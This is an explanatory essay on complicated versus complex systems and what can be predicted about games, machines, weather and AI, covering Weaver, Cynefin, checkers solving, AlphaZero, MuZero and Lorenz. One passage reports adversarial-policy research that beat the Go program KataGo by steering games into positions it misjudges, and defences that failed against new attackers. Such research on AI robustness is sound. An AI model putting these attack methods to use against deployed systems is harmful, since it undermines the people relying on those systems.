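# Complicated and complex systems: what can be predicted about games, machines, weather, climate, organisms and AI

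## What is the difference between a complicated system and a complex one?

Researchers in many fields, from physics to management, distinguish complicated systems from complex ones. A complicated system has many parts, but its behaviour follows fixed, known rules, and someone with enough patience can work it out from the parts. A mechanical watch is a common example. A complex system's overall behaviour arises from interactions among its parts, so nobody can work it out by studying each part alone. Flocks, storms, cities and markets are all called complex.

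The distinction matters chiefly for prediction. Some writers use it to warn planners. Others argue from it that science has limits. Jobst Landgrebe, an artificial intelligence (AI) entrepreneur, and the philosopher Barry Smith list seven features of complex systems and conclude that human-level AI is impossible. How well the distinction supports such arguments depends on exactly what it is, and the literature gives several conflicting answers.

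The best-known illustration comes from *Complicated and Complex Systems* (2002), a health policy discussion paper that Glouberman and Zimmerman wrote for a Canadian government commission. It compares a simple problem, following a recipe, with a complicated one, sending a rocket to the moon, and a complex one, raising a child. A tested recipe gives good results every time, and the cook needs no special training. A moon rocket takes formulae and specialists from many fields, but one successful launch makes the next more likely to succeed, because rockets resemble each other in the ways that matter. Raising one child gives parents experience but does not assure success with the next. Expertise in raising children helps but is neither necessary nor sufficient, and some uncertainty always remains. Glouberman and Zimmerman added that this is no reason for pessimism, since people look forward to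 raising children.

Their main subject was health care reform. Most Canadian provinces were then merging independent institutions into regional systems, while the United Kingdom was breaking up a regional system into independent institutions, and both hoped to become more efficient. If a health system were like a rocket, they reasoned, planners could ignore local history and find the structure that works everywhere. The opposing reforms suggest that health systems are complex, but the evidence is weak, because two governments can also disagree about a merely complicated problem when one of them is wrong.

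Glouberman and Zimmerman also say that people can predict the weather, the stock market and the next drip of a tap only within limits. Unlike a child, a tap has few parts and does not learn, so the reason its drips are hard to time must differ from the reason a childhood is hard to plan.

### The vocabulary of prediction

The state of a system is everything needed to describe it at one moment. A pendulum's state consists of two numbers, the angle of the string and the speed of the swing (negative when it swings back). All the possible pairs of those numbers make up the pendulum's phase space, which can be drawn as a flat sheet with angle along one edge and speed along the other. A swinging pendulum traces a loop on that sheet. The atmosphere's state includes wind, temperature, pressure and moisture at every point, so its phase space has too many dimensions to draw.

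A system is deterministic if the same state always leads to the same next state. Writing x(t) for the state at time t, a deterministic system obeys

x(t+1) = F(x(t)),

where F is the rule that carries one state to the next. A model is a stand-in for a system, in words, equations or code, from which people draw conclusions about the real thing. The schoolbook formula for small swings, T = 2π√(L/g), is a model. It gives the time T of one full swing from the length L of the string and the strength of gravity g, and comes to about two seconds for a string one metre long. It ignores air resistance, so the pendulum it describes never comes to rest.

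Feedback occurs when part of a system's output returns to it as input. A thermostat uses feedback to damp changes in temperature. Glouberman and Zimmerman describe a feedback loop that amplifies crowding in emergency rooms. Crowded emergency rooms receive more money, the money comes out of less urgent services, and the loss of those services sends more people to the emergency rooms. Emergence is the appearance of a pattern in the whole that no part has alone. A traffic jam can creep backwards along a motorway while every car in it moves forwards. Adaptation is change through learning or evolution, as when a population of bacteria becomes resistant to an antibiotic because the survivors multiply. A complex system whose parts learn or evolve is a complex adaptive system, and its F changes over time.

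Prediction has two senses. Trajectory prediction means predicting which state a system will be in at a particular time, such as whether it will be raining in Leeds at noon on Thursday. Statistical prediction means predicting how often, or within what range, states of a certain kind will occur, such as how many wet days Leeds has in an average October. A system can be practically impossible to predict in one sense but easy to predict in the other.

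### Weaver's billiard table

Warren Weaver of the Rockefeller Foundation used that contrast to classify scientific problems in *Science and Complexity* (1948). He began with a single ivory ball on a billiard table, a problem of simplicity with only a few variables. Two or three balls are harder to analyse. Ten or fifteen, as in pool, become unmanageable, in his view only because of the labour of following so many variables in detail. With millions of balls on a huge table, the problem becomes easier again. Nobody can trace one ball, but statistics can give the average number of balls that hit a stretch of rail each second and the average distance a ball travels between collisions.

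Weaver called this disorganised complexity, and noted that statistical methods work only when the balls move helter-skelter. If the balls started in a row and moved along parallel paths, they would never hit each other, and the methods would no longer apply.

His other example is a life insurance company, which has no idea when a given customer will die and still has dependable knowledge of how often deaths will occur. Physicists have a precise theory of how one ball strikes another. The insurer has nothing comparable for a single death and does well anyway, so ignorance about the parts need not prevent prediction of the whole. (It does help that most deaths are independent of each other, which an epidemic upsets.)

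Weaver saw a large, neglected region of organised complexity between the single ball and the million balls, where many variables are connected in an orderly way and averages leave out what matters. Examples include why an evening primrose opens when it does and what the price of wheat depends on. Their organisation, rather than the number of variables, distinguishes these problems. Weaver wanted science to learn to deal with them within fifty years, and hoped that electronic computers and mixed teams of specialists, like those that had planned convoys during the war, would make this possible. The fifty years ended in 1998 with mixed results. Biologists can say a good deal about what a gene is, but nobody can reliably predict what wheat will cost next year. Weaver's scheme is still in use, and *Next-Generation Simulation Illuminates Scientific Problems of Organised Complexity* (2024) restates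 it with complexity and randomness as the two criteria.

Faster computers reduce the labour of calculation that Weaver describes in his account of the pool table, but they don't remove a second difficulty, which he omits. Each collision between round balls magnifies any small error in direction, so even a fast computer with a perfect theory of impact soon misplaces the balls unless someone measured the opening shot with extreme precision.

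### Cynefin

Half a century after Weaver, the distinction became a management tool. Dave Snowden, who worked on knowledge management at IBM, developed a framework called Cynefin (a Welsh word, pronounced roughly kuh-NEV-in). *Leading in Uncertainty*, a Government of Canada job aid on leadership, dates the framework to 1999. Its best-known statement is Snowden and Boone's *A Leader's Framework for Decision Making* (2007, reprinted 2025), which sorts the situations managers face by how cause and effect are related.

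In a simple context, everyone can see how cause and effect are related, and the manager applies best practice. In a complicated one, it takes an expert to find the relation, as when a mechanic diagnoses a knocking engine. In a complex context, people understand why things happened only in retrospect, so Snowden and Boone advise small experiments that are safe to fail. In a chaotic context, there are no manageable patterns, and the manager must act first and think afterwards. A fifth label, disorder, covers cases where nobody can tell which of the others applies. "Chaotic" here means a breakdown of order, whereas chaos in physics is behaviour under fixed rules in which tiny differences in the starting state grow exponentially.

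Snowden and Boone contrast a Ferrari, which an expert can take apart and reassemble without changing it, with the Brazilian rainforest, which is in constant flux. They also place the Apollo 13 emergency in the complex domain, since none of the engineers knew beforehand what would work. Glouberman and Zimmerman, however, use a moon rocket as their main example of a complicated system. Both placements are reasonable, because Snowden and Boone's framework, Cynefin, classifies the situation facing a person who has to make a decision. A burst oxygen tank and a shortage of time can move a spacecraft into the complex domain within minutes without changing its physics. Cynefin is therefore a guide to acting under ignorance, but it cannot show that a system is unpredictable in itself.

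### A difference of type, or two scales?

Roberto Poli of the University of Trento argues in *A Note on the Difference Between Complicated and Complex Social Systems* (2013) that the difference lies in the systems themselves and is one of type, not degree, so making a system more complicated never makes it complex. People understand a complicated system by taking it apart into smaller and smaller pieces, and a complex one by analyzing what it does. The two analyses seldom match, because one part can perform several functions and several parts can perform the same one. The number of parts is definite, Poli adds, but the functions have no fixed limit unless someone restricts the system's surroundings. He also holds that a model can in principle capture a complicated system entirely, whereas every model of a complex system is incomplete and diverges from it over time, however much data people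 collect. He attributes all this to what he calls creativity, which includes the capacity to learn and to reframe a situation.

Poli's argument depends most on his point about models, which is also his least secure. Every model of a real object leaves something out. The pendulum formula, for example, leaves out air resistance, so its predictions soon become wrong. In practice, we want to know how quickly a model's predictions diverge from the object's behavior and whether what it omits matters to the question. Poli makes the stronger claim that models are incomplete in a way no refinement can fix, but he only summarizes the argument for this, which he takes from the theoretical biologist Robert Rosen.

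Poli also draws the line between complicated and complex systems in an odd place. He holds that physics deals only with complicated systems, and in a footnote he treats chaos as the product of a mechanical system. This would make the atmosphere complicated rather than complex, yet his own rule of thumb counts disproportionate effects of small inputs as a sign of complexity, and such effects are common in weather. One can adopt Poli's definition, but it does not separate what people can predict from what they cannot.

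Others doubt that there is a line between complicated and complex systems. *How can we think the complex?* argues that systems can be only partially ordered by complexity, with no unambiguous division. Within an agreed frame of reference, people can sometimes say which of two systems is more complex, but for many pairs they cannot. *Anticipation Next* (2021) classifies problems by how many factors they have and how strongly those factors interact. It calls a problem complicated when many factors interact little and complex when many factors interact strongly.

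*Societal Systems* (Andersson, Törnberg and Törnberg, 2014) goes further and treats complicatedness and complexity as separate qualities, so a system can have a great deal of both. A follow-up, *Wickedness and the anatomy of complexity* (Andersson and Törnberg, 2018), plots the two qualities as the axes of a plane. A computer is high on the complicated axis because it has many kinds of parts in nested levels, and each part fits in only one place. A shoal of fish is high on the complex axis because it has a great many parts of very few kinds, all on one level and free to form and break contact. Removing an ant from a colony does little harm, but removing the liver from a body is fatal. Large societies, and ecosystems over evolutionary time, are high on both axes. Andersson and Törnberg call these systems wicked, after the planners' term for problems that seem to resist solution.

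Andersson and Törnberg classify organisms as complicated, which contradicts Poli. They reason that the body's ordinary cells can leave descendants only through egg and sperm. A cell therefore has nothing to gain by competing with the rest of the body (cancer is the obvious exception), and evolution can fit the parts closely together. The disagreement is partly about definitions, since Poli asks whether a thing can learn and change, while Andersson and Törnberg ask how its parts are arranged. A bacterium, for example, can have an intricate interior and still belong to an evolving population. Poli grants that a system can be both complicated and complex. Two scales suit such cases better than a single line, though neither scale has a unit, and Andersson and Törnberg admit that where to place examples on them is still disputed.

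The scheme Andersson and colleagues proposed in 2014 explains why engineering works. Jon Schmidt, a structural engineer, summarises their argument in *Complicated + Complex = Wicked*, in STRUCTURE magazine. Designers give each part a fixed interface, so that people can change the inside of one part without affecting the others, and they assume that the surroundings stay constant or vary regularly. A model built on those assumptions holds for what Andersson and colleagues call the short run, a period long enough for something to happen but short enough for the assumptions to stay true. In a wicked system, the system's own activity changes its parts and rules, so the short run may be very short.

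### Do complex systems have causes?

In a post for his firm, The Cynefin Company, Snowden went further than the Cynefin article. He wrote that complex systems are non-causal in the Newtonian sense, and that people can predict aspects of them but never the outcome of the whole. He has put it more softly elsewhere. For Cognitive Edge, the same firm under its formal name, he wrote that a complex adaptive system has no "linear material cause" at system level, only a set of possibilities and plausibilities. In the New Zealand magazine Management, he described patterns of causality that do not repeat. He can say how an existing snowflake formed, but not what the next one will look like.

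The literal version fails on his own example, the snowflake. A snowflake grows by ordinary physics. The temperature and humidity it meets on the way down determine whether it becomes a plate or a needle, and we can safely predict that snow crystals in general will have six-fold symmetry. Nobody knows the path one flake takes through the cloud, but the conditions along that path still cause its shape. Glouberman and Zimmerman say complex systems have "mutual causality", meaning causes that run in both directions, and every step in their emergency-room loop is causal. Snowden's practical advice also depends on causes. He and Boone report that one group method for dealing with hospital infections lowered their incidence by as much as 50 per cent, which would be impossible if nothing in a complex system had effects.

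The weaker version, that the same cause does not produce the same effect twice, is often true of systems that carry their history. A pricing trick that won customers last year may fail this year because competitors have adapted to it. But the claim depends on adaptation, so it does not apply to every complex system.

The phrase "the outcome of the whole" is ambiguous. If it means every detail, then Ferraris are unpredictable too, since no mechanic can say where each drop of oil will be. If it means any quantity that belongs to the whole, Weaver's insurer is a counterexample, because the death rate of a human population is such a quantity and companies stake their solvency on predicting it. A plague would upset the mortality tables, as Snowden could reply, but this shows only that statistical prediction has conditions, which is a much weaker claim than "never". On The Jim Rutt Show, Snowden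 divided systems into those whose future states people can define and those of which they can understand only the present. Statistical prediction fits neither category, because it doesn't specify a single future state but is still reliable enough for an insurer to use.

### Five obstacles to prediction

The word "unpredictable" covers at least five different problems, which the formula x(t+1) = F(x(t)) helps to distinguish. A forecaster needs the starting state, the rule F, and the means to apply F repeatedly.

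Sometimes the starting state and the rule are both known, but there are too many possibilities to compute. With sensitivity to the starting state, a small error in x(0) grows until the forecast is worthless, even if the rule is perfect and the computer is fast enough. Structural model error means that the F in the model's equations differs from the F in the world. Rules or kinds of parts may also change, so that last year's F no longer holds or the state needs new variables. For example, Weaver praised the statistics of the telephone exchange, but tables of calls from 1948 had no column for text messages, which did not yet exist. Finally, a system may react to being forecast, which is called reflexivity. If people hear a forecast that wheat will be scarce next spring and buy now, their buying changes the price that was being forecast.

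The remedies differ accordingly. Faster computers help with the number of possibilities, finer instruments with the starting state, and better science with the equations. Changing rules make old data misleading, however plentiful the data, and under reflexivity even a sound forecast can spoil itself once it is public. Six familiar systems meet these obstacles in different combinations:

| System | Too many possibilities | Sensitivity to the starting state | Errors in the equations or rules of the model | Rules or parts that change | Reaction to being forecast |
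|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Yes, the main obstacle | No: players know the position exactly | No: the rules are complete | No | Only through the players |
| Aircraft | Some: engineers cannot test every combination of faults and conditions | Little in steady flight, more in turbulent air | Some, which flight tests reduce | Slowly, through wear and repair | No |
| Atmosphere (daily weather) | Yes: no computer can follow every eddy | Yes, the main obstacle | Yes, for clouds and other small processes | No: the physical laws stay fixed | No |
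| Climate (averages over decades) | Yes, as for the weather | Little for long averages, more for single years | Yes, a main obstacle | The physics no; forests and human emissions yes | Only through people, who may cut emissions |
| Bacterium | Yes: a vast number of molecular states | Yes: a few molecules can tip the outcome | Yes: many reactions are poorly known | Yes, by mutation over generations | No, though it responds to its surroundings |
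| Stock market | Yes | Probably, but hard to separate from the rest | Yes: nobody has agreed equations | Yes: new firms, laws and traders | Yes |

The atmosphere is complex but not adaptive, although writers often group it with markets and societies, which are both. It is complex by the ordinary definition because storms and jet streams arise from the interaction of air, water and heat, and nobody could predict them from a single parcel of air. But its parts do not learn or evolve through natural selection, and publishing a forecast of a hurricane's track does not change where the hurricane goes. The laws that governed the wind in 1900 still govern it, so forecasters can test a model on decades of past weather and expect the results to hold. Someone who tests a trading rule on decades of past prices has much less reason to expect this, since other traders have the same prices and may have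 found the same rule.

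## Why can games and machines be modelled so well?

People invented chess, so nobody has to discover its laws. In the formula x(t+1) = F(x(t)), x is the position, and the rules specify F completely. The next position also depends on the player's move, a, so the formula for a game is x(t+1) = F(x(t), a). Both players know the whole state, which includes the pieces on the board and any earlier moves that affect castling or the rules on repeated positions. Nothing outside the game changes the state, and the final score is exact. A computer can apply the rules millions of times in little computing time, so it can generate as many practice games as anyone wants. In the interview *Barry Smith on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Smith drew on the same properties when he called chess, Go and many video games closed systems, in which mathematics can find winning strategies.

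The remaining difficulty is the number of possible positions. Checkers has about 5 × 10²⁰. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on games and machine learning, gives 10⁴⁷ for chess, and *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) gives about 10¹⁷² for Go. A computer that examined a billion billion positions a second could examine them all in under ten minutes for checkers, but would need more than 10²¹ years for chess. The universe is about 1.4 × 10¹⁰ years old.

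### Solving checkers

Solving a game means working out its result when neither player makes a mistake. *Checkers Is Solved* (Schaeffer, Burch and colleagues, 2007) distinguishes three levels of solution. An ultra-weak solution gives the result of perfect play but no strategy for achieving it. A weak solution also gives such a strategy from the starting position. A strong solution gives the result from every position that can arise. Schaeffer's team solved checkers weakly and found that perfect play leads to a draw.

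Jonathan Schaeffer's group at the University of Alberta began trying to solve checkers in 1989. Schaeffer (2007) later called the effort naïve, given the computers of the time. IEEE Spectrum's *Checkers Solved* describes the method as a two-pronged search that had to examine only a fraction of the possible games.

One search ran backwards from the end of the game. The program listed every position with one piece on the board, where the side that has the piece has won. It then listed every position with two pieces, from which play either reaches a one-piece position or repeats, and continued up to ten pieces. This gave the exact value of 39 trillion positions, which the group compressed into 237 gigabytes. The tables for up to eight pieces took seven years to compute, from 1989 to 1996, and then the group stopped because the rest was still too hard. When the group started again in 2001, it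 recomputed those tables in a month.

The other search ran forwards from the opening until the lines of play reached the tables. It could skip most lines, because a proof that Black can draw needs only one adequate reply to each of White's moves. With b moves available at each turn, looking d turns ahead requires examining about bᵈ positions. Alpha-beta search drops lines that cannot change the result, and in the best case it examines only about the square root of that number. For 8 moves and 20 turns, this reduces 10¹⁸ positions to 10⁹. The group had to solve 19 of the roughly 300 three-move openings. Schaeffer and colleagues estimate that the forward search covered 10¹⁴ positions, or one in every five million.

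The proof yields a program that never loses at checkers, though it may not show how to win if the opponent blunders. No person could check the whole calculation by hand, so confidence in it rests on consistency checks and independent verification of some components. Schaeffer and colleagues expected Othello to be the next popular game solved, and chess to remain unsolved for a long time without new technology. In 2023 Hiroki Takizawa reported a computer proof that Othello is also a draw. Chess is still unsolved, although exhaustive tables now cover every ending with up to seven pieces.

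### How AlphaZero and MuZero learn

A program can play superbly without solving the game. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, describe AlphaZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind that learned chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) by playing against itself. It has a neural network, which is a formula with a very large number of adjustable settings, written θ. For a position s the network gives

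(p, v) = f_θ(s),

where p assigns a probability to each move and v estimates the result, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. The settings start at random, so the early games are nonsense.

To choose a move in training, the program runs 800 simulated continuations from the current position. In each one it favours moves that the network rates as probable, that have led to good positions in earlier simulations, and that it has so far tried seldom. It then picks its actual move in proportion to how often the simulations chose each one. These proportions, written π, tend to be a better guide than p, because they take account of what happens several moves later. The program plays both sides in this way until the game ends and the rules give the result z. It then adjusts θ to reduce the quantity

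l = (z − v)² − π·log p + c‖θ‖².

Here (z − v)² penalises a wrong forecast of the result, −π·log p penalises move probabilities that differ from those from the search, and c‖θ‖² keeps the settings from growing too large. A better network improves the next search, which gives the network better targets.

AlphaZero learned chess in nine hours by playing 44 million games against itself, using more than 5,000 specialised chips. It then played 100 games against Stockfish, the computer chess champion of 2016, winning 28 and drawing 72. The margin may overstate AlphaZero's advantage, because Stockfish was limited to a fixed minute per move and one gigabyte of memory for storing positions, conditions that did not suit it. It is harder to dispute that a program went from random moves to the top level of chess within a day, without seeing a human game.

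AlphaZero did have the rules, however. Silver and colleagues state that the search uses perfect knowledge of them to work out the position after each imagined move, to recognise the end of a game and to score it. MuZero, a later DeepMind program, has to learn a substitute. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, built it from three functions, which they trained together:

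- The representation function turns what the program observes, such as recent board positions, into a list of numbers.
- The dynamics function takes that list and a possible move, and produces a new list and any immediate reward.
- The prediction function takes a list and gives move probabilities and an expected result, as AlphaZero's network does.

To train, the program takes a stretch of a game it has played, runs the model five moves forward, and adjusts all three functions so that their outputs match the rewards, the results and the search's choices. The lists of numbers don't have to correspond to a chessboard, as long as they carry the information that matters for choosing moves. MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it at Go. It also played 57 Atari video games from the screen images. In every Atari game it beat the best earlier program that learns a model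 of the game, and in 42 of them it outscored the previous record holder, R2D2, which learns no model.

MuZero still gets some information from the rules. It receives the list of legal moves in the actual position, though not in the positions it simulates, and the real game supplies every result. Its learned version of F could become accurate because the true F was always available to correct it. In Go, Schrittwieser and colleagues let the trained program search up to a hundred times longer than in training, and it kept improving, just as a program with perfect rules did. In the Atari games, the benefit stopped at around 100 simulations. They suggest that the learned model was less accurate there. If so, this would be a small case of structural model error, where looking further ahead adds little because the model is faulty.

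### Landgrebe and Smith's account of AlphaGo

AlphaGo, the predecessor of AlphaZero, beat a top professional at Go in 2016. Landgrebe and Smith, in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, call this a stunning but narrow achievement. In their account, the method works in rule-determined settings "with a low-dimensional phase space". They say the engineers supplied "carefully packaged examples" of play, which the software used to generate new strategies by playing against itself, without any knowledge of the rules.

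The part about examples is accurate for the original AlphaGo, which, as *Learning to Play* notes, first learned from databases of games. It is not accurate for AlphaGo Zero or AlphaZero, which were given the rules but no examples. Both programs appeared in 2017, five years before the book. MuZero also had no examples, and had to learn most of the rules. Landgrebe and Smith may mean only that the software is not aware of the rules it applies, as they go on to say, but whether software understands the rules does not affect how well a game can be modelled. They also say that AlphaGo partially solved Go, but by the definitions Schaeffer and colleagues use, it did not solve Go at any level.

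The stability of Go's phase space explains the success at Go far better than low dimension does. Go is not "low-dimensional" in the ordinary sense of the word. A pendulum's phase space has two dimensions, while a Go position takes 361 numbers to describe, one for each point on the board. Each point is empty, black or white, which gives 3³⁶¹, or about 10¹⁷², arrangements. But the phase space is fixed. No game will ever introduce a third colour of stone or a 362nd point, so a program that has practised for a day will still face the same kinds of things on its last day of use. Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, come closer to this explanation when they list the lack of a stable phase space among the marks of a complex system.

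Their narrower conclusion still holds after the corrections. DeepMind's engineers chose the games, connected the programs to them and defined what counted as winning, and they trained a separate copy of AlphaZero for each game. The programs' results therefore do not show that such a program could find a well-defined game in the world for itself.

### Why engineers can predict machines

Nobody wrote the rules that steel and air obey, but engineers can design a machine so that a small set of known rules is enough to model it. In *Why machines do not understand*, Landgrebe and Smith (2023) class machines as logic systems, meaning systems whose behaviour explicit equations can capture. Their 2026 paper adds that a complicated system need not be a complex one. Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review*, a review of their book, stresses that logic systems have fixed boundary conditions, so an engineer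 can pick one out from the rest of the universe. Much of engineering consists of keeping those conditions fixed.

Casings, seals and filters keep out dust and damp, and fuses stop a fault in one circuit from reaching the next. These protections, and the fixed interfaces that Andersson and colleagues describe, let an engineer analyse one part at a time. Engineers also limit the operating range. A steel beam under a moderate load bends twice as far when the load doubles, and springs back when the load is removed. Beyond a certain load, it stays bent and this simple rule fails. The designer makes the beam strong enough that it should never reach that limit, so the rule only has to hold for the loads that occur.

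Engineers then use tests to find errors in their calculations. Regulators require an airliner's wings to withstand one and a half times the greatest load expected in service. In February 2006 engineers in Toulouse bent the wing of an Airbus A380 until it broke, at about 1.45 times that load. The calculation had been slightly wrong. Models of machines are less exact than models of board games, even for something as well understood as a metal wing, but Airbus could find this error on the ground and reinforce the wing before any passenger flew.

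Feedback reduces the need for prediction altogether. Suppose a hill would slow a car by d kilometres an hour, and a cruise control responds to a drop in speed of e by adding enough power to recover Ke. The remaining drop satisfies e = d − Ke, so

e = d/(1 + K).

With K = 9, a hill that would have cost 10 kilometres an hour costs one. The controller has no map of the road and no forecast of the gradient. (K cannot be as large as one likes, because a strong correction that arrives late makes the speed swing up and down.)

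### Known rules, unknown outcomes

Knowing all of a system's rules does not guarantee that we can predict what it will do. The mathematician John Conway's Game of Life, which became famous in 1970, is an example. It runs on an endless grid of square cells, each alive or dead and each with eight neighbours. At every step, a live cell with two or three live neighbours stays alive, a dead cell with exactly three comes to life, and every other cell dies or stays dead. The game has no players and involves no chance. Yet a five-cell pattern called the R-pentomino takes 1,103 steps to settle into a collection of 116 live cells. Nobody would guess this from the starting pattern, and people found it out by running the game.

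No method can work out what every program will eventually do without running it. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop, a result now called the undecidability of the halting problem. Suppose a program H could. Then one could write a program D that applies H to D's own code and does the opposite, running for ever if H outputs "stops" and stopping if H outputs "runs for ever". Whatever H outputs about D is wrong, so H cannot exist. Mathematicians have shown how to build a working computer out of patterns in the Game of Life, so the same limit applies there, and no method can determine for every starting pattern whether it will eventually die out.

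The theorem covers all patterns and an unlimited future, so it does not stop anyone from finding the state of a given pattern after a thousand steps. It also does not apply to a finite grid, which must eventually repeat itself, though even a grid of 10 by 10 cells has about 10³⁰ states. The physicist Stephen Wolfram has a broader idea, computational irreducibility, which is that many systems have no shortcut, meaning that no calculation can reach the outcome with much less work than following every step. Proving this for a particular system is usually very hard. A simple pendulum does have a shortcut, because a formula gives its position an hour from now without calculating the minutes between. Many patterns have one too. A small pattern called the glider moves one cell diagonally every four steps, so anyone can say where it will be after four million steps, provided that nothing gets in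 its way.

Landgrebe and Smith mention the halting problem as an example of mathematical impossibility, but their case against human-level AI does not depend on it. In their 2026 paper, they accept that people could compute a complex system's dynamics if they knew the equations and starting data, but deny that anyone can obtain these. The Game of Life has the opposite difficulty, since we know its rules exactly but have no general shortcut for working out what will happen.

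A double pendulum, which is one pendulum hanging from the end of another, shows that even a machine with two moving parts can be hard to predict. Two angles and two speeds describe its state, and its equations are in mechanics textbooks, so it counts as a logic system. Its small swings are regular, but its large ones are chaotic, and two large swings that seem to start identically soon diverge. Engineers can still balance a double pendulum upright with sensors and a motor, because the controller corrects it many times a second and only has to predict its motion until the next correction.

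The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that occasional serious accidents are unavoidable in some technologies, including some large plants, however careful the staff. These technologies combine interactive complexity with tight coupling. Interactive complexity means that small failures in separate parts can combine in ways that the designers did not expect and the operators cannot see. Tight coupling means that one event follows another too quickly for anyone to step in. Perrow called the accidents normal because they are unavoidable in such systems, not because they are frequent.

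His leading case was the nuclear power station at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. On 28 March 1979 the pumps that fed water to the steam generators stopped. Backup pumps started, but someone had left their valves shut after maintenance. Pressure in the reactor rose, and a relief valve opened to release it but then stuck open. A light on the control panel went out, and the operators thought the valve had closed, but the light showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. Cooling water poured out through the open valve. The operators also judged from another instrument that the system had too much water, so they cut back the emergency supply. More than two hours passed before anyone blocked the leak, and about half of the reactor core melted.

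Each of these faults was ordinary, which supports Perrow. But the accident was more foreseeable than his theory suggests. In 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, whose reactor came from the same manufacturer, and operators there also cut back the emergency water. That reactor was running at low power and was not damaged. An engineer at the manufacturer warned colleagues in writing of what could happen at higher power, but the warning did not reach the operators at Three Mile Island. Perrow's argument is stronger as a claim about the number of possible combinations. A plant with 1,000 parts has about 500,000 pairs of parts that could fail together and about 166 million sets of three. No one can test them all or give each the attention that the combination at Three Mile Island needed.

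### Predicting the player

A game program also has untested combinations, in the positions that never came up in its training. Predicting what a particular program will do in those positions is a separate problem from predicting the game, and knowing the rules of Go perfectly does not solve it.

Some predictions about players are easy. Chess players use the Elo system, which gives each player a rating R and estimates the probability that A beats B (with a draw counted as half a win) as

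1/(1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)).

A lead of 400 rating points gives an expected score of about 91 per cent. Someone can use the ratings to bet on the stronger player without being able to predict its moves. A person who could reliably predict them would play just as well. This is statistical prediction without trajectory prediction, as with Weaver's insurer, and it works because many different sequences of moves all count as a win.

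The formula treats strength as a single number, so if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, A should beat C even more often. In 2022 Wang and colleagues found an exception with KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program and far better than any human. They trained a second program, the adversary, only on games against a frozen copy of KataGo, whose network it could consult to anticipate replies. With less than 14 per cent of the computing used to train KataGo, the adversary won more than 97 per cent of games against it at superhuman settings. It won 72 per cent even when KataGo examined ten million positions for each move. Yet most amateurs could beat the adversary. It beat KataGo by steering the game towards positions in which KataGo let it capture a large ring-shaped group of stones, a danger that human players see easily. Human experts learned the method and used it to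 beat several superhuman programs.

KataGo's developer responded by adding such positions to its training. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested this defence and two others. Some stopped known attacks, but none withstood newly trained adversaries. The strengthened KataGo of May 2024 examined 65,536 positions a move and still lost 56 per cent of games to a new version of the ring attack. Tseng and colleagues then put a copy of KataGo through nine rounds in which attacker and defender took turns to improve. The final defender beat all the earlier attackers, but a new one, trained with less than 5 per cent of the defender's computing, won 81 per cent of games when the defender searched only briefly. Longer searches made attacks harder and increased the computing they needed. Replacing the network with one of a different design did not remove the weakness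 either.

Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play itself causes the weakness. A program that plays only copies of itself gets little practice in positions that neither copy would aim for, and an adversary can steer the game into them. This is distribution shift, even though the rules of the game never change. It also limits the advantage of unlimited practice data, since 20 million games can all leave out the same kind of position. Image classifiers and language models also fail on inputs designed to defeat them. The checkers program from Alberta has no such gap, because its proof includes an answer to every legal move by an opponent, sensible or not. KataGo's rating, by contrast, summarises only its results against the opponents it has played.

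## Why do weather forecasts lose their skill after about two weeks?

Forecasts of daily weather lose their skill after about two weeks, meaning that they come no closer to the actual weather than the average for that place and time of year would. This happens even though the laws that govern the air do not change and forecasters have no opponent searching for gaps in their methods. Physicists wrote down most of the equations in the nineteenth century. The main ones are the Navier–Stokes equations, which apply Newton's laws of motion to fluids. Better instruments and computers have postponed the loss of skill, but the meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued in 1969 that they could not postpone it indefinitely.

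### How forecasters compute the weather

A forecast starts from observations. Satellites supply most of them, and balloons, aircraft, ships, buoys and ground stations supply the rest. The readings contain errors and leave large gaps, so forecasters cannot simply copy them into a model. They use data assimilation, which takes the model's own forecast from a few hours earlier and corrects it towards the new readings. For a single temperature, the corrected value is

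x_new = x_f + K(y − x_f), with K = σ_f²/(σ_f² + σ_y²),

where x_f is the earlier forecast, y is the reading, and σ_f and σ_y are their typical errors. Suppose the forecast was 10 °C with a typical error of 2 degrees, and a thermometer reads 12 °C with a typical error of 1 degree. Then K is 0.8 and the estimate is 11.6 °C. Forecasting centres do this for the whole atmosphere at once, and a reading in one place also corrects the estimates around it.

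The model divides the atmosphere into boxes, which are about 10 kilometres wide in the best global models (Palmer 2024, *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples*). One layer covering the Earth contains about five million boxes, and a model may have more than a hundred layers. The computer uses the current wind, temperature, pressure and moisture in each box and its neighbours to calculate the values for that box a few minutes ahead, and then repeats the calculation. If each step covers seven and a half minutes, a ten-day forecast takes 1,920 steps.

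Most clouds are narrower than 10 kilometres, but the model treats the air inside a box as uniform. It therefore needs parameterisations, simplified formulas that stand in for processes too small for it to represent. One formula might estimate, from a box's average temperature and humidity, how much rain its clouds produce. These formulas are a major source of structural model error. The same averages can occur with different clouds, so most weather models now add some random variation to the formulas, a practice that Palmer dates to 1999. Smaller boxes reduce the need for parameterisation, but halving their width requires four times as many boxes and about twice as many time steps, or about eight times the computing.

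### Lorenz's three equations

In 1961 Lorenz, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, restarted a run of a simple weather model using numbers from a printout. The printout gave three decimal places, while the computer had used six. The new run followed the old one for a while and then lost all resemblance to it.

Lorenz (1963), in *Deterministic Nonperiodic Flow*, found the same behaviour in a much smaller system. He took Barry Saltzman's equations for a fluid heated from below and kept only three variables:

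dX/dt = σ(Y − X)
dY/dt = X(r − Z) − Y
dZ/dt = XY − bZ.

X measures how fast the fluid overturns, Y the temperature difference between rising and sinking currents, and Z how far a graph of temperature against height departs from a straight line. The constants σ, r and b are usually set to 10, 28 and 8/3. The state circles one of two lobes in phase space, crosses to the other after an irregular number of turns, and never exactly repeats.

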